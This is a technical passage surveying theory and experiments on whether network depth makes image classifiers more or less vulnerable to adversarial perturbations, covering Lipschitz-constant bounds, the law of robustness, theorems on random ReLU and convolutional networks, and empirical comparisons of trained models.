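How large the constant really is at initialization was an open question until recently. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, settle it for very wide networks without biases (the constants that a layer adds to its results). Their networks have d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of N units each, which makes L + 1 layers of weights. The weights have variance 2/N, except in the last layer, where the variance is 1. The October 2026 version of the paper proves that, with high probability, the L2 Lipschitz constant lies between two fixed multiples of

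√( d · ln(eL) ) = √( d · (1 + ln L) ).

For L∞ perturbations, d replaces √d and the depth factor stays the same. The table compares how this factor and the product bound grow with depth in a network of constant width, relative to their values with one hidden layer.

| Hidden layers | Growth of the product bound | Growth of √ln(eL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 11,600 | 1.8 |
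| 100 | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | 2.4 |

The theorem does not specify the two multiples, so the last column gives a rate of growth and not exact ratios between networks.

The logarithm appears because the Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of the output across all inputs. At any one input, the slope in a given direction is a random number whose typical size barely depends on depth. Two inputs have nearly the same gradient if they lie within a distance that shrinks roughly as 1/L², so the number of distinct gradients is about L raised to a multiple of d. The maximum of K Gaussian numbers grows only as √(2 ln K), which gives √(d ln L). The fast-changing gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues found in deep random networks therefore raise the worst-case sensitivity only slightly.

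The matching bounds require the layer width N to be at least a constant times d · L⁶ · ln(eL). For MNIST images (d = 784) and ten hidden layers (L = 10), this is about 2.6 billion units per layer even if the constant is 1. The upper bound alone requires d · L⁴ · ln²(eL), or about 85 million, with the same constant. Nobody builds networks this wide, and although the bounds may also hold for narrower ones, the theorem does not cover a ten-layer network with a few hundred units per layer.

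A companion result is closer to practice. Once N exceeds a constant times L² · ln(eL), the gradient's length at a single fixed input is √d up to constant factors, whatever the depth. With ten hidden layers and a constant of 1, the threshold is about 330 units. An attacker who computes the gradient of a freshly initialised network at one image should therefore find about the same slope with one hidden layer as with ten.

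The conclusion is weaker for networks with biases. For common random biases, Dirksen and colleagues obtain the same lower bound but an upper bound of √d · (√L + √ln N), up to constants, so the true growth with depth lies somewhere between √ln(eL) and √L. Their proof compares the network with a copy that has no biases, but the two behave alike only for inputs beyond a distance from the origin that grows as 3^L. An earlier paper by the same group had an upper bound for these networks that was exponential in depth, so the exponential growth came from the earlier method of proof.

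### Why the product overestimates sensitivity

A random square layer with He weights stretches one direction by a factor of 2.83 but a typical vector by only √2. ReLU then switches off about half the units, which halves the squared length and brings the typical factor down to 1. The product bound assumes the worst direction at every layer and ignores the units that ReLU switches off.

A perturbation reaches the bound only if it leaves each layer pointing in exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) shows that when these directions are random, the alignment between them approaches 1/π, or about 0.32, in wide layers, even if an adversary could choose which units are active. If each layer stretched one direction far more than all others, the bound would therefore be too large by a factor of about π for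 each pair of neighbouring layers, or about 97 for five layers. Real layers usually stretch several directions by similar amounts, so this argument supports a smaller correction for them.

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks with two layers of weights. The product takes little computation, which helps explain why people still use it.

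### Initial weights and average sensitivity

Some researchers measure the average effect of a perturbation instead of the worst case. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, define perturbation stability as

P(f, ε) = average of ‖∇f(x)ᵀ (x − x̂)‖₂,

where x̂ is a random point within L2 distance ε of the input x. The average runs over inputs, random points and initial weights. Despite the name, a larger value means a more sensitive network. They derived upper bounds for ReLU networks without biases, with L layers of weights, m units per hidden layer, d inputs and o outputs. The bounds apply to "lazy" training, in which a very wide network fits the data while its weights barely move. Write A for √(L³m/d) · e^(−m/L³). Up to constants, the bounds on P/ε are as follows.

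| Initialization | Variance of hidden weights | Bound on P/ε | Stated effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | 1/m | (A + √(o/d)) · 0.707^(L−2) | Helps exponentially |
| He | 2/m | A + √(o/d) | Hurts polynomially |
| NTK (neural tangent kernel) | 2/m | √(L³m/o) · e^(−m/L³) + 1 | Hurts polynomially |

Depth gives no protection under LeCun initialization because it shrinks the network's margin and gradient by the same factor, as a comparison with the He row shows. LeCun weights have half the variance of He weights, so multiplying every LeCun weight by √2 produces a He network. Without biases, this multiplies the outputs by 2^(L/2), which is 32 for ten layers. As in the previous section's rescaling argument, neither the predictions nor the distance to the decision boundary changes. If the He network has a margin of 3.2 and a margin gradient of length 1.6 at some input, the LeCun network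 has a margin of 0.1 and a gradient of length 0.05, so the ratio of margin to gradient length is 2 for both networks.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that small initial weights can also make the signal vanish in a deep network, leaving it impossible to train. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks with LeCun initialization are hard to train, but they treat this as a tradeoff for robustness.

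The claim that depth reduces robustness under He initialization is also doubtful, at least before training. A weight variance of 2/m compensates for the units that ReLU switches off, so the variance of the gradient stays the same from layer to layer, as in Balduzzi and colleagues' calculation. The root-mean-square change in the output is therefore at most √(2o/d) · ε at any depth, or 0.16 · ε for MNIST with ten classes. By contrast, the bound in the table rises more than a hundredfold when a network with 1,000 units per layer goes from five layers to ten.

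Bounds on a network's sensitivity differ enormously. Zhu and colleagues converted the product bound of Huang and colleagues into their own measure for NTK initialization. For a network with ten layers, 10,000 units per layer and ten outputs, the converted bound is about 579,000 · ε and Zhu and colleagues' own bound is 1.05 · ε, ignoring constants in both.

In their experiments with fully connected networks of two to ten layers on MNIST, sensitivity rose with depth under He initialization and fell under LeCun, which agrees with the table. The average does not rise with depth in untrained He networks, so a rise would have to come from training. The experiments also measured sensitivity without dividing by the margin, so a network with smaller outputs counts as more robust.

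An average over random perturbations is a poor guide to adversarial ones. In 784 dimensions, the gradient's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/28 of the gradient's length. Szegedy and colleagues tested an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused a 5% error rate, while adversarial changes with an average standard deviation of 0.058 caused a 100% error rate.

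### Input size matters more than depth

The number of inputs clearly affects the gradients of a random network, even if depth has little effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √d growth in vulnerability they derived for linear classifiers also holds for almost any feedforward ReLU network at initialization. The result applies to L∞ perturbations, and to other norms if the perturbation budget keeps the change per pixel constant as d grows.

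The proof also treats the gradient as a sum over paths. A deeper or wider network has more paths, but He initialization gives each path a smaller weight. The two effects cancel exactly, so the gradient's size does not depend on how the layers are arranged. The proof assumes that ReLU switches off half of the units independently of the weights, which is only approximately true. It does not cover residual networks. Replacing strided layers with average pooling makes the gradients smaller.

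This agrees with the theorem of Dirksen and colleagues, who use an unusual scaling in the first and last layers. With the usual He variances in both layers, their L∞ constant becomes √d · √ln(eL), up to a fixed multiple, where d is the input dimension and L is the number of hidden layers. Enlarging images from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies √d by 8, while going from one hidden layer to a hundred multiplies √ln(eL) by 2.4.

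### What training changes

All of these results assume independent random weights, and training destroys that independence. Training can increase the layers' norms and align the directions that successive layers stretch most. In the trained AlexNet, the convolutional layers after the first had norms of 7 to 11, well above the 2.83 of a random square layer. Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work. They mention one recent extension to lazily trained networks, but it requires smooth activation functions, and its upper bound grows exponentially with depth.

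Scaman and Virmaux trained small fully connected ReLU networks, with 20 units per layer, to reproduce a random function of two variables. Because each network had only two inputs, the researchers could search a fine grid for the steepest slope, which closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant.

| Layers of weights | Product bound | Their improved bound | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
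| 4 | 33 | 21 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 73 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

As depth increased from four layers to ten, the product grew by a factor of 583, while the approximate true constant grew by a factor of 2.6. At ten layers, the product was more than 1,000 times the approximate true constant. Most of the apparent growth in sensitivity therefore came from the looseness of the bound, although the deepest network did have a steeper maximum slope.

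Their convolutional networks on MNIST had too many inputs for a grid search, so they could only establish lower limits on the Lipschitz constant. The steepest slopes they found were 25.5 for four layers, 22.2 for five, 43.6 for seven and 107.8 for ten. This fourfold increase is better evidence against depth than the product bound, which rose from 174 to 4.5 million. It still doesn't measure robustness, because a network whose constant and margins are both four times as large has the same certified radius. A steep slope may also make no practical difference if it is far from any real image.

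Training method and duration also affect a network's gradients. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels and trained similar convolutional networks at four image sizes. After ordinary training, the gradients still grew in proportion to √d. Increasingly strong adversarial training reduced and eventually removed this growth, but lowered accuracy somewhat. As training continued, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, so stopping early gave more robust networks. These experiments did not vary depth, but networks of different depths may be at different points in this process after the same number of training passes.

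### The law of robustness

One line of theory does apply to trained networks, because it concerns any network that fits its training data, however it came by its weights. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a network with p parameters that fits n examples with d inputs and noisy labels. If its training error is below the noise level by an amount γ, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

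γ · √( nd / p ),

up to logarithmic factors. Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a function whose constant stays small takes about nd.

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 3,072 inputs, nd is about 154 million. The square root in the formula is 2.8 for a network with 20 million parameters and 1.4 for one with 80 million. These figures are only indicative, because the proof requires isoperimetry, which real images may not satisfy. Isoperimetry roughly means that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average.

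Depth does not appear in the law's formula, so a deep, narrow network and a shallow, wide one with the same number of parameters have the same limit, apart from logarithmic factors. The law therefore implies a disadvantage for networks with few parameters, whatever their depth. It is consistent with the product bound, even though the law seems to favour large networks and the product bound small ones. The law gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of every network that fits the data, the product gives an upper bound, and the true value can lie anywhere between them.

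Depth does matter when weights can be arbitrarily large. The original proof assumes that weights grow at most polynomially, and Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law still holds for two-layer ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor. With m hidden units and n training examples, the Lipschitz constant of these networks must be at least of order √(n/m), so a smooth fit takes roughly one unit per training example. A third layer therefore makes it possible, in principle, to fit data smoothly with fewer parameters, but nothing suggests that ordinary training finds such solutions.

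Other extensions change the assumptions about the data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops isoperimetry and suggests that about n parameters, instead of nd, may be enough for general data. The corresponding lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grows as n^(1/d). This factor is 224 for 50,000 points in two dimensions but 1.004 for CIFAR-10, where the bound imposes practically no restriction. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers a broader class of concentrated distributions, mixtures of different groups, networks with several outputs, and examples that depend on one another.

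*The Price of Robustness* (2026) adapts the law to classifiers. A classifier that fits its training data with far fewer than nd parameters must have either a large Lipschitz constant or low confidence in its predictions. This version is more useful for comparing networks because it accounts for both confidence and the Lipschitz constant, and rescaling the outputs cannot improve one without worsening the other.

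A smooth fit to the training data also does not guarantee robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, show this for squared loss. If a network has Lipschitz constant K and training loss R, and the labels have noise variance σ², then its loss under perturbations of length ρ is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

σ² − (√R + Kρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, R = 0.09 and Kρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.09, and making the network smoother raises this lower bound to as much as 0.16. The gap arises because the network has fitted noise in the labels, which a small Lipschitz constant cannot undo.

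## Proofs that random networks, shallow or deep, can be fooled

Several theorems prove that networks with random weights have adversarial inputs, which an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant cannot prove. Some of these theorems cover networks with a single hidden layer, so shallowness alone does not protect a network. A random network has learned nothing, so there are no correct labels to compare its outputs with. In these theorems, a perturbation is therefore adversarial if it flips the sign of the network's single output and is small compared with the input's L2 norm.

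### Two layers with random weights

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, consider networks with one hidden layer, and therefore two layers of weights:

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ_{ℓ=1…k} a_ℓ · ψ(w_ℓ · x).

Here k is the number of hidden units and ψ is the activation function. The components of each weight vector w_ℓ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. Each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d, so its components are typically about 1 in size.

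The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability.

The output is of order 1. Each product w_ℓ · x is a standard Gaussian variable. The output is a sum of k terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, divided by √k, so its variance is the average of ψ(w_ℓ · x)². For ReLU this average is ½, so the output is typically about 0.7 in size.

The gradient also has length of order 1, because its average squared length equals the average of the squared slope of ψ, which for ReLU is again ½.

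Finally, the gradient hardly changes over distances well below √d. With a smooth activation function, the second derivative of f is about 1/d in any fixed direction and, up to logarithmic factors, about 1/√d in the worst direction. Moving the input by a distance r therefore changes the gradient by at most about r/√d, which is small compared with the gradient when r is much smaller than √d.

Within that region the network is almost linear. If the output is 0.7 and the slope along the gradient stays near 0.7, a step of length 1 brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer one flips its sign. The input has length √d, so the step is about 1/√d of the input's length. For a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, that is 1.8%, up to a constant factor. For ReLU, the estimated distance to the boundary (the output divided by the gradient's length) behaves like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian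 variable. Its median is 0.67, or 1.2% of the length of a CIFAR-10 input.

Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested that networks are easy to fool because they are too close to linear, and Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as confirming this idea.

ReLU needs a separate argument because its slope jumps at zero. Bubeck and colleagues bound the number of hidden units that switch on or off, instead of bounding second derivatives. The probability that a unit switches is the angle between the old and new inputs divided by π. For a perturbation of length 1 at right angles to a 3,072-dimensional input, that is about 0.6%, so nearly all the terms in the gradient stay the same. An attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the weights, so the bound has to hold for every perturbation of that size at once, which is harder to prove. Bubeck and colleagues prove it first on a fine grid of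 perturbations and then show that little can change between neighbouring grid points.

They add that, for ReLU, a step along the direction Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ would work as well as a step along the gradient. This direction does not depend on the input, so the same perturbation, added or subtracted, can fool the network on many inputs.

The ReLU theorem requires the width k to be at least a constant times d · log²d and far below an exponential function of a power of d. If the unspecified constants were 1, no width would meet both conditions for d = 3,072. The theorem therefore describes behavior as d grows large, and the evidence for realistic sizes comes from experiments.

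### Experiments with one to six hidden layers

Bubeck and colleagues generated random networks with one to six hidden layers of equal width and gave them random inputs of length √d. For each input, they looked for the smallest multiple η of the gradient, up to 20 in either direction, that flipped the output's sign.

With one hidden layer, both the smallest η and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as d and k varied, as the theory predicts. Once d and k were both larger than 50, a single step flipped the sign for all 10,000 samples. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but the d and k they needed appeared to grow with depth.

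The network had to be larger, without a larger perturbation. Some small, deep networks resisted a gradient step, and we cannot tell why from the success rate. Such a network might give every input the same sign, or its gradient might change too quickly for one step to work. The success rate also does not measure distance to the boundary. At d = 50 the input has length about 7, and if the gradient has length 0.7, the limit on η allows steps of up to 14. The roughly constant η is better evidence that the boundary is close, because a step of fixed length is a smaller fraction of the input's length as d grows.

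### From two layers to many

Work on deeper networks began slightly earlier. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) studied random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. A random matrix that greatly reduces the number of dimensions can still produce a change in any output direction, even after ReLU has switched off many of its inputs. The gradient therefore cannot vanish anywhere near x, and an attacker who follows it in small steps will flip the sign of the output within a relative distance of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the result holds without the narrowing and that convolutional networks have the same weakness.

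Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced the requirement that layers narrow with a much milder one, that the widths of different layers do not differ exponentially. They write the change in the gradient between two inputs as a sum with one term per hidden layer, which comes from the units in that layer that switch on or off. Everything that reaches a layer has passed through the narrowest layer before it, and that narrowest layer's width determines how fine a grid of perturbations the proof has to check. They conclude that a single gradient step is enough to fool the network.

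For a network with ℓ hidden layers, the proof gives an upper limit of C^ℓ · √(log(1/δ)/d) on the relative size of the step, where C is a constant and δ is the probability of failure. This limit grows exponentially with depth, but because it is only an upper limit, it does not show that deeper networks need larger perturbations. The proof also requires the narrowest layer to have at least (Cℓ · log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where d_max is the largest width. Even with one hidden layer, equal widths and C = 1, the network would need roughly 10^780 inputs.

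Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width, which had left open the possibility that exponentially wide networks are safer. Their result also covers the infinite-width limit. They prove that the network is nearly linear around x along the gradient. They don't need to prove this for other directions, because the attack uses only the gradient. The gradient depends on the same random weights as the network, so they fix the few combinations of weights that the gradient reveals and treat the rest as freshly drawn.

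### Convolutional networks

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses a geometric argument. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, and a rotation does not change the distribution of random Gaussian weights, so any fixed input is equivalent to a random one. In high dimensions, a region that covers a substantial share of a sphere lies close to almost every point on it, a property related to isoperimetry. If the network's output is positive for a substantial share of inputs and negative for another substantial share, almost every input therefore has a close neighbour whose output has the opposite sign.

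This argument works at any depth for odd activation functions such as tanh, where ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), because the whole network is then odd too and gives each sign to exactly half of the inputs. Only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can have any weights that do not depend on it. For a fully connected network of any depth with 3,072 inputs, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that an adversarial input exists within a distance of 20% of the original input's length, but it does not provide a way to find that input.

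Daniely's guarantee is weaker for convolutional layers because it depends on the number of channels at each position rather than the total number of inputs. A colour image has only three channels, which makes the guarantee empty. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) obtains a relative distance of about 1/√d, where d counts all inputs, and proves that one gradient step finds the perturbation with probability at least 95%. Daniely and Mehalel point out that even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of this size, so the distance is essentially the smallest possible. Their theorem covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself. It also requires that the number of channels not grow much from layer to layer, which may exclude ordinary designs that go from three colour channels to dozens in the first layer.

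| Theorem | Depth and activation | Width | Relative perturbation | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Constant depth, ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | About 1/√d, with logarithmic factors | Many small gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One hidden layer, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also above about d · log²d | About 1/√d | One gradient step |
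| Bartlett and colleagues | Constant depth, ReLU | No exponential gap between layers | About 1/√d, times a constant that grows with depth | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Constant depth, almost any activation | Any width that grows with d | Slightly more than 1/√d | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional: constant depth for ReLU, any depth for odd activations | No upper limit | At most about 1/√(channels per position) | No method given |
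| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, constant depth, smooth | Channels must not grow much between layers | About 1/√d | One gradient step |

### A deep network that gives every input the same sign

All the ReLU theorems in the table assume that depth stays constant as the input dimension d grows. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that such results require some limit on depth. If a random ReLU network has at least d³ hidden layers of a suitable width, then with probability at least 0.9 its output varies by a fraction of only about √(log d / d) across all inputs of the same length. The output then has the same sign for every input, so every attack fails, however large the perturbation.

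Montanari and Wu describe the depth in this example as exponential, but the theorem only requires the depth to be the cube of the input dimension. For an input dimension of 3,072, that is still 29 billion layers, each with at least 10^279 units, which is far beyond any practical network. Bartlett and colleagues do not know how sensitivity changes between constant depth and this depth.

The underlying effect begins at ordinary depths. If two inputs form an angle θ, their images after a wide random ReLU layer form a smaller angle θ′, given by

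cos θ′ = ( sin θ + (π − θ) · cos θ ) / π.

ReLU outputs are never negative, so the vectors representing different inputs point in increasingly similar directions as they pass through the layers. Applying the formula layer by layer gives the chance that a very wide network assigns opposite signs to two perpendicular inputs. A similar calculation gives the correlation between the gradients before and after a perturbation of relative size 1/√3072 whose direction does not depend on the weights.

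| Hidden layers | Chance of opposite signs for two perpendicular inputs | Correlation of gradients before and after a small perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 29% | 0.98 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 3% | 0.59 |

A random network with 100 hidden layers thus gives nearly all inputs the same sign. Its decision boundary can still be close to most of those inputs, because the formula hardly shrinks very small angles and the gradient is as large relative to the output as in a shallow network. An attacker moves along the gradient rather than towards a random input.

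### Trivial robustness, masking and real robustness

A network that outputs the same sign for every input is only trivially robust. On a test set with two equally common classes, its accuracy is 50% with or without an attack, and the attack success rate is zero.

For deep networks that are balanced, meaning that they give each sign to a substantial share of inputs, Montanari and Wu instead think one gradient step will probably find adversarial inputs less easily, because random functions become rougher with depth. That would be gradient masking, since isoperimetry guarantees that a balanced network has adversarial inputs at any depth. For example, if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 3,072 dimensions and the network gives each sign to half of them, at most about 5% of inputs can be farther from the boundary than 3.6% of their length. Montanari and Wu have not proved that depth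 makes one gradient step less effective, and they note that it makes no difference with linear activations, since the whole network is then a single linear function.

The gradient correlations in the table suggest how large this effect might be. They fall far more slowly than the halving per layer that Balduzzi and colleagues derived for unrelated inputs. A single-step attack should therefore remain effective at ten hidden layers, but an iterative attack should have a clear advantage at a hundred.

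For real robustness, a network must classify inputs from both classes correctly and keep its decision boundary far from the data. Isoperimetry rules this out for a balanced classifier whose inputs are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. Images occupy only a small part of their input space, so a trained network's boundary could in principle stay far from them. The theorems about random weights do not show that adding or removing layers would move the boundary away from images.

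### How close the boundary can be

The theorems so far give upper bounds on the distance to the boundary. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2021) proves a lower bound for random networks with infinitely wide hidden layers and any combination of convolutional layers, fully connected layers, skip connections and pooling. With high probability, the relative distance from a given input to the boundary is at least 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, in every Lp norm, including L2 and L∞. If the direction is chosen without knowledge of the weights, the input can move by a constant fraction of its length before it reaches a boundary.

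Depth does not appear in this lower bound. The only feature of the architecture that affects the bound is how much the network reduces the number of pixels before its final layers. Depth is therefore unlikely to change how the distance scales with the number of inputs, at least while the network is balanced. It could still change the constant considerably, because the guaranteed distance is very small. For 3,072 inputs, no reduction in pixels and a 5% chance of failure, the guaranteed L2 distance is about 0.0007% of the input's length, more than 2,000 times smaller than 1/√d.

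Attacks on finite random networks matched the predicted scaling when the networks had about 100 inputs or more. De Palma and colleagues then trained a small residual network (one with skip connections) on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, training barely changed the distance from real images to the nearest adversarial input their attack found. On CIFAR-10, training reduced this distance to about a third. They suggest that the CIFAR-10 networks may have relied on noise-like features, since accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

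Daniely and Schacham ran a similar check across depths. They trained networks with two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to distinguish even from odd MNIST digits. They scaled the images to a length of 28, so one unit of distance is 1/√d of the length. At each depth, gradient descent found adversarial inputs within a few units of most of the 1,000 images they tried. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they were trained and their hidden layers had equal width.

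### Trained two-layer networks

None of the proofs for fully random networks applies directly to trained ones. Theorems on trained networks mostly cover two-layer networks, so they can show that shallow networks are vulnerable, but not whether deeper ones are more or less vulnerable.

Montanari and Wu summarise a result by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir on two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Assuming that training ends with every example classified correctly, the network is not robust if there are at most about √d training examples, where d is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 images that is about 55 examples, and the actual training set has 50,000.

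*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022) studies the opposite extreme, where data is unlimited. The networks predict a number instead of a class. The target is a quadratic function, xᵀBx plus a constant, where B is a fixed matrix and the inputs x are Gaussian. The network has m hidden units with quadratic activations, and stochastic gradient descent trains it on a new example at each step. The paper measures sensitivity by the average squared length of the network's gradient with respect to its input, divided by the same quantity for the target function.

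Training makes the network learn the m directions in which the target varies most strongly. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of B in decreasing order, which measure the strength of these directions, then for large m and d

sensitivity = (λ₁² + … + λ_m²) / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²), and test error = 1 − sensitivity.

Test error is measured relative to a model that always predicts zero. If all d directions are equally strong and the network has half as many hidden units as inputs, both sensitivity and error are 0.5. The narrow network is more stable than the target only because it has learned just half of the directions. With at least as many hidden units as inputs, the error falls to zero and the network is exactly as sensitive as the target function.

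Lazy training, which barely moves the weights, can make a network easier to fool. Dohmatob and Bietti show that the trained network can inherit the sensitivity of its random starting point, especially if the initial weights are badly scaled.

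## Experiments on image classifiers trained without a defence

Most theorems about trained networks cover at most two layers, so the evidence on how depth affects the robustness of real classifiers comes from experiments. The effect of depth is hard to isolate because extra layers usually also add parameters, raise clean accuracy and change training time, each of which can affect robustness. Several groups have compared image classifiers given only ordinary training, without adversarial examples, and their conclusions conflict.

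### Adding layers to a small network

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had a theoretical reason to expect depth to help. They argue that classifiers are easy to fool when they are not flexible enough for their task. Their example uses small square images with one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also 0.05 brighter in the first class and 0.05 darker in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by adding up the brightness of the pixels. For 2 × 2 images, a change of L2 length 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier can respond to the direction of the line, and fooling it takes a change of length 0.71.

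Results on real images were less consistent. Fawzi and colleagues trained polynomial classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, with every image scaled to length 1. The average perturbation that fooled them rose from 0.08 for a linear classifier to 0.19 for a quadratic one and 0.24 for a cubic one. For classifiers separating aeroplanes from cars, the figures were 0.04, 0.03 and 0.04.

To test the effect of depth, the researchers trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10. Each layer had 50 channels, 5 × 5 filters, ReLU and a pooling step. They stopped training early where necessary, so that all three networks had an error rate of about 35%. They attacked the networks with DeepFool, which uses gradients to look for the nearest decision boundary, and measured robustness as the length of the perturbation it found divided by the length of the image. Robustness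 rose substantially from one layer to two but only marginally from two to three. Changing the number of channels in the one-layer network made almost no difference. They also compared the 16-layer and 19-layer versions of VGG, a standard design, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For both, a perturbation of about 0.3% of the image's length was enough to change the predicted class.

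A larger parameter count probably does not explain the gain on CIFAR-10. Each extra layer adds 62,500 weights, but its pooling shrinks the input to the final fully connected layer. If each pooling step halves the image's width and height, and the final layer maps directly to the ten classes, the three networks have roughly 130,000, 100,000 and 140,000 weights, from shallowest to deepest. However, the deeper networks also had more pooling, and the networks probably trained for different lengths of time. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that both pooling and training time affect a network's gradients.

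In *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, Kent (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about depth. Kent compared a network to a chaotic system, in which nearly identical starting points drift apart over time, and treated each layer as one time step. The "susceptibility ratio" is the size of the change in the output divided by the size of the perturbation that caused it. Kent found the perturbations with five gradient steps and took the ratio's geometric mean over images and perturbation sizes.

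The main experiment used convolutional networks with batch normalization and no skip connections. Kent trained them on Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of food, and attacked only images that every network classified correctly. The table gives the susceptibility ratios.

| Layers | 32 channels | 64 channels | 128 channels | 256 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 579 | 610 | 587 | 577 |
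| 4 | 1,470 | 1,658 | 1,632 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 2,224 | 2,537 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 2,361 | 2,401 | 2,485 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 3,163 | 3,019 | 2,988 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 2,046 | 2,214 | 3,103 | 2,472 |

Going from two layers to four multiplies the ratio by 2.5 to 2.9, while going from four to 64 multiplies it by only 1.3 to 1.9. The number of channels has little effect.

The table also allows a rough comparison of depths at a fixed parameter count. The number of weights in a convolution between two hidden layers is proportional to the square of the number of channels, so the network with two layers and 256 channels has about as many of these weights as each of the networks with 16 layers and 64 channels and with 64 layers and 32 channels. Their ratios are 577, 2,401 and 2,046 respectively. The deeper networks are roughly four times as susceptible, and parameter count cannot explain the difference.

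Before training, the ratio grew much more steeply with depth. With 32 channels and random inputs, it rose from 0.75 for two layers to 109 for 32 layers. Batch normalization may be responsible, since Soleymani and colleagues proved that normalization layers can make sensitivity grow exponentially with depth.

Depth mattered far less in ResNets, a family of networks with skip connections. The trained versions with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers had ratios of 781, 791, 854, 893 and 847. ResNet-152 is only 8% more susceptible than ResNet-18, although it has more than eight times as many layers.

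The susceptibility ratio ignores the margin, so rescaling the logits changes the ratio. However, Kent checked the ratio against accuracy under attack and found a correlation of −0.91 at one perturbation size. The attack was weak because it used only five gradient steps, but if the deeper networks masked their gradients more than the shallower ones, the true difference in robustness is even larger than the measured one.

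### Comparing published ImageNet models

Two studies of published ImageNet models also disagree. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?*, tested eight networks, from the 8-layer AlexNet (43% error) to ResNet-152 (25% error), on 10,000 images that all eight classified correctly. Each of their three attacks computes a single direction at the original image and moves along it until the label changes. The more accurate networks, which were mostly the deeper ones, generally took larger perturbations to fool. For one photograph of a tiger shark, the largest change to any pixel was 1 out of 255 for VGG-16, 5 for ResNet-50 and 9 for ResNet-152.

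Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 models and found AlexNet the most robust. They used iterative attacks that aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, and searched for the smallest perturbation that worked on each of up to 1,000 images. For the six models with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, the L∞ size of this perturbation roughly followed

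0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate).

The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, 0.018 for ResNet-152 and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate of the 18 models. Halving the error rate reduces the perturbation by 0.02. The trend was the same when the experiment was repeated on 327 images that all the models classified correctly.

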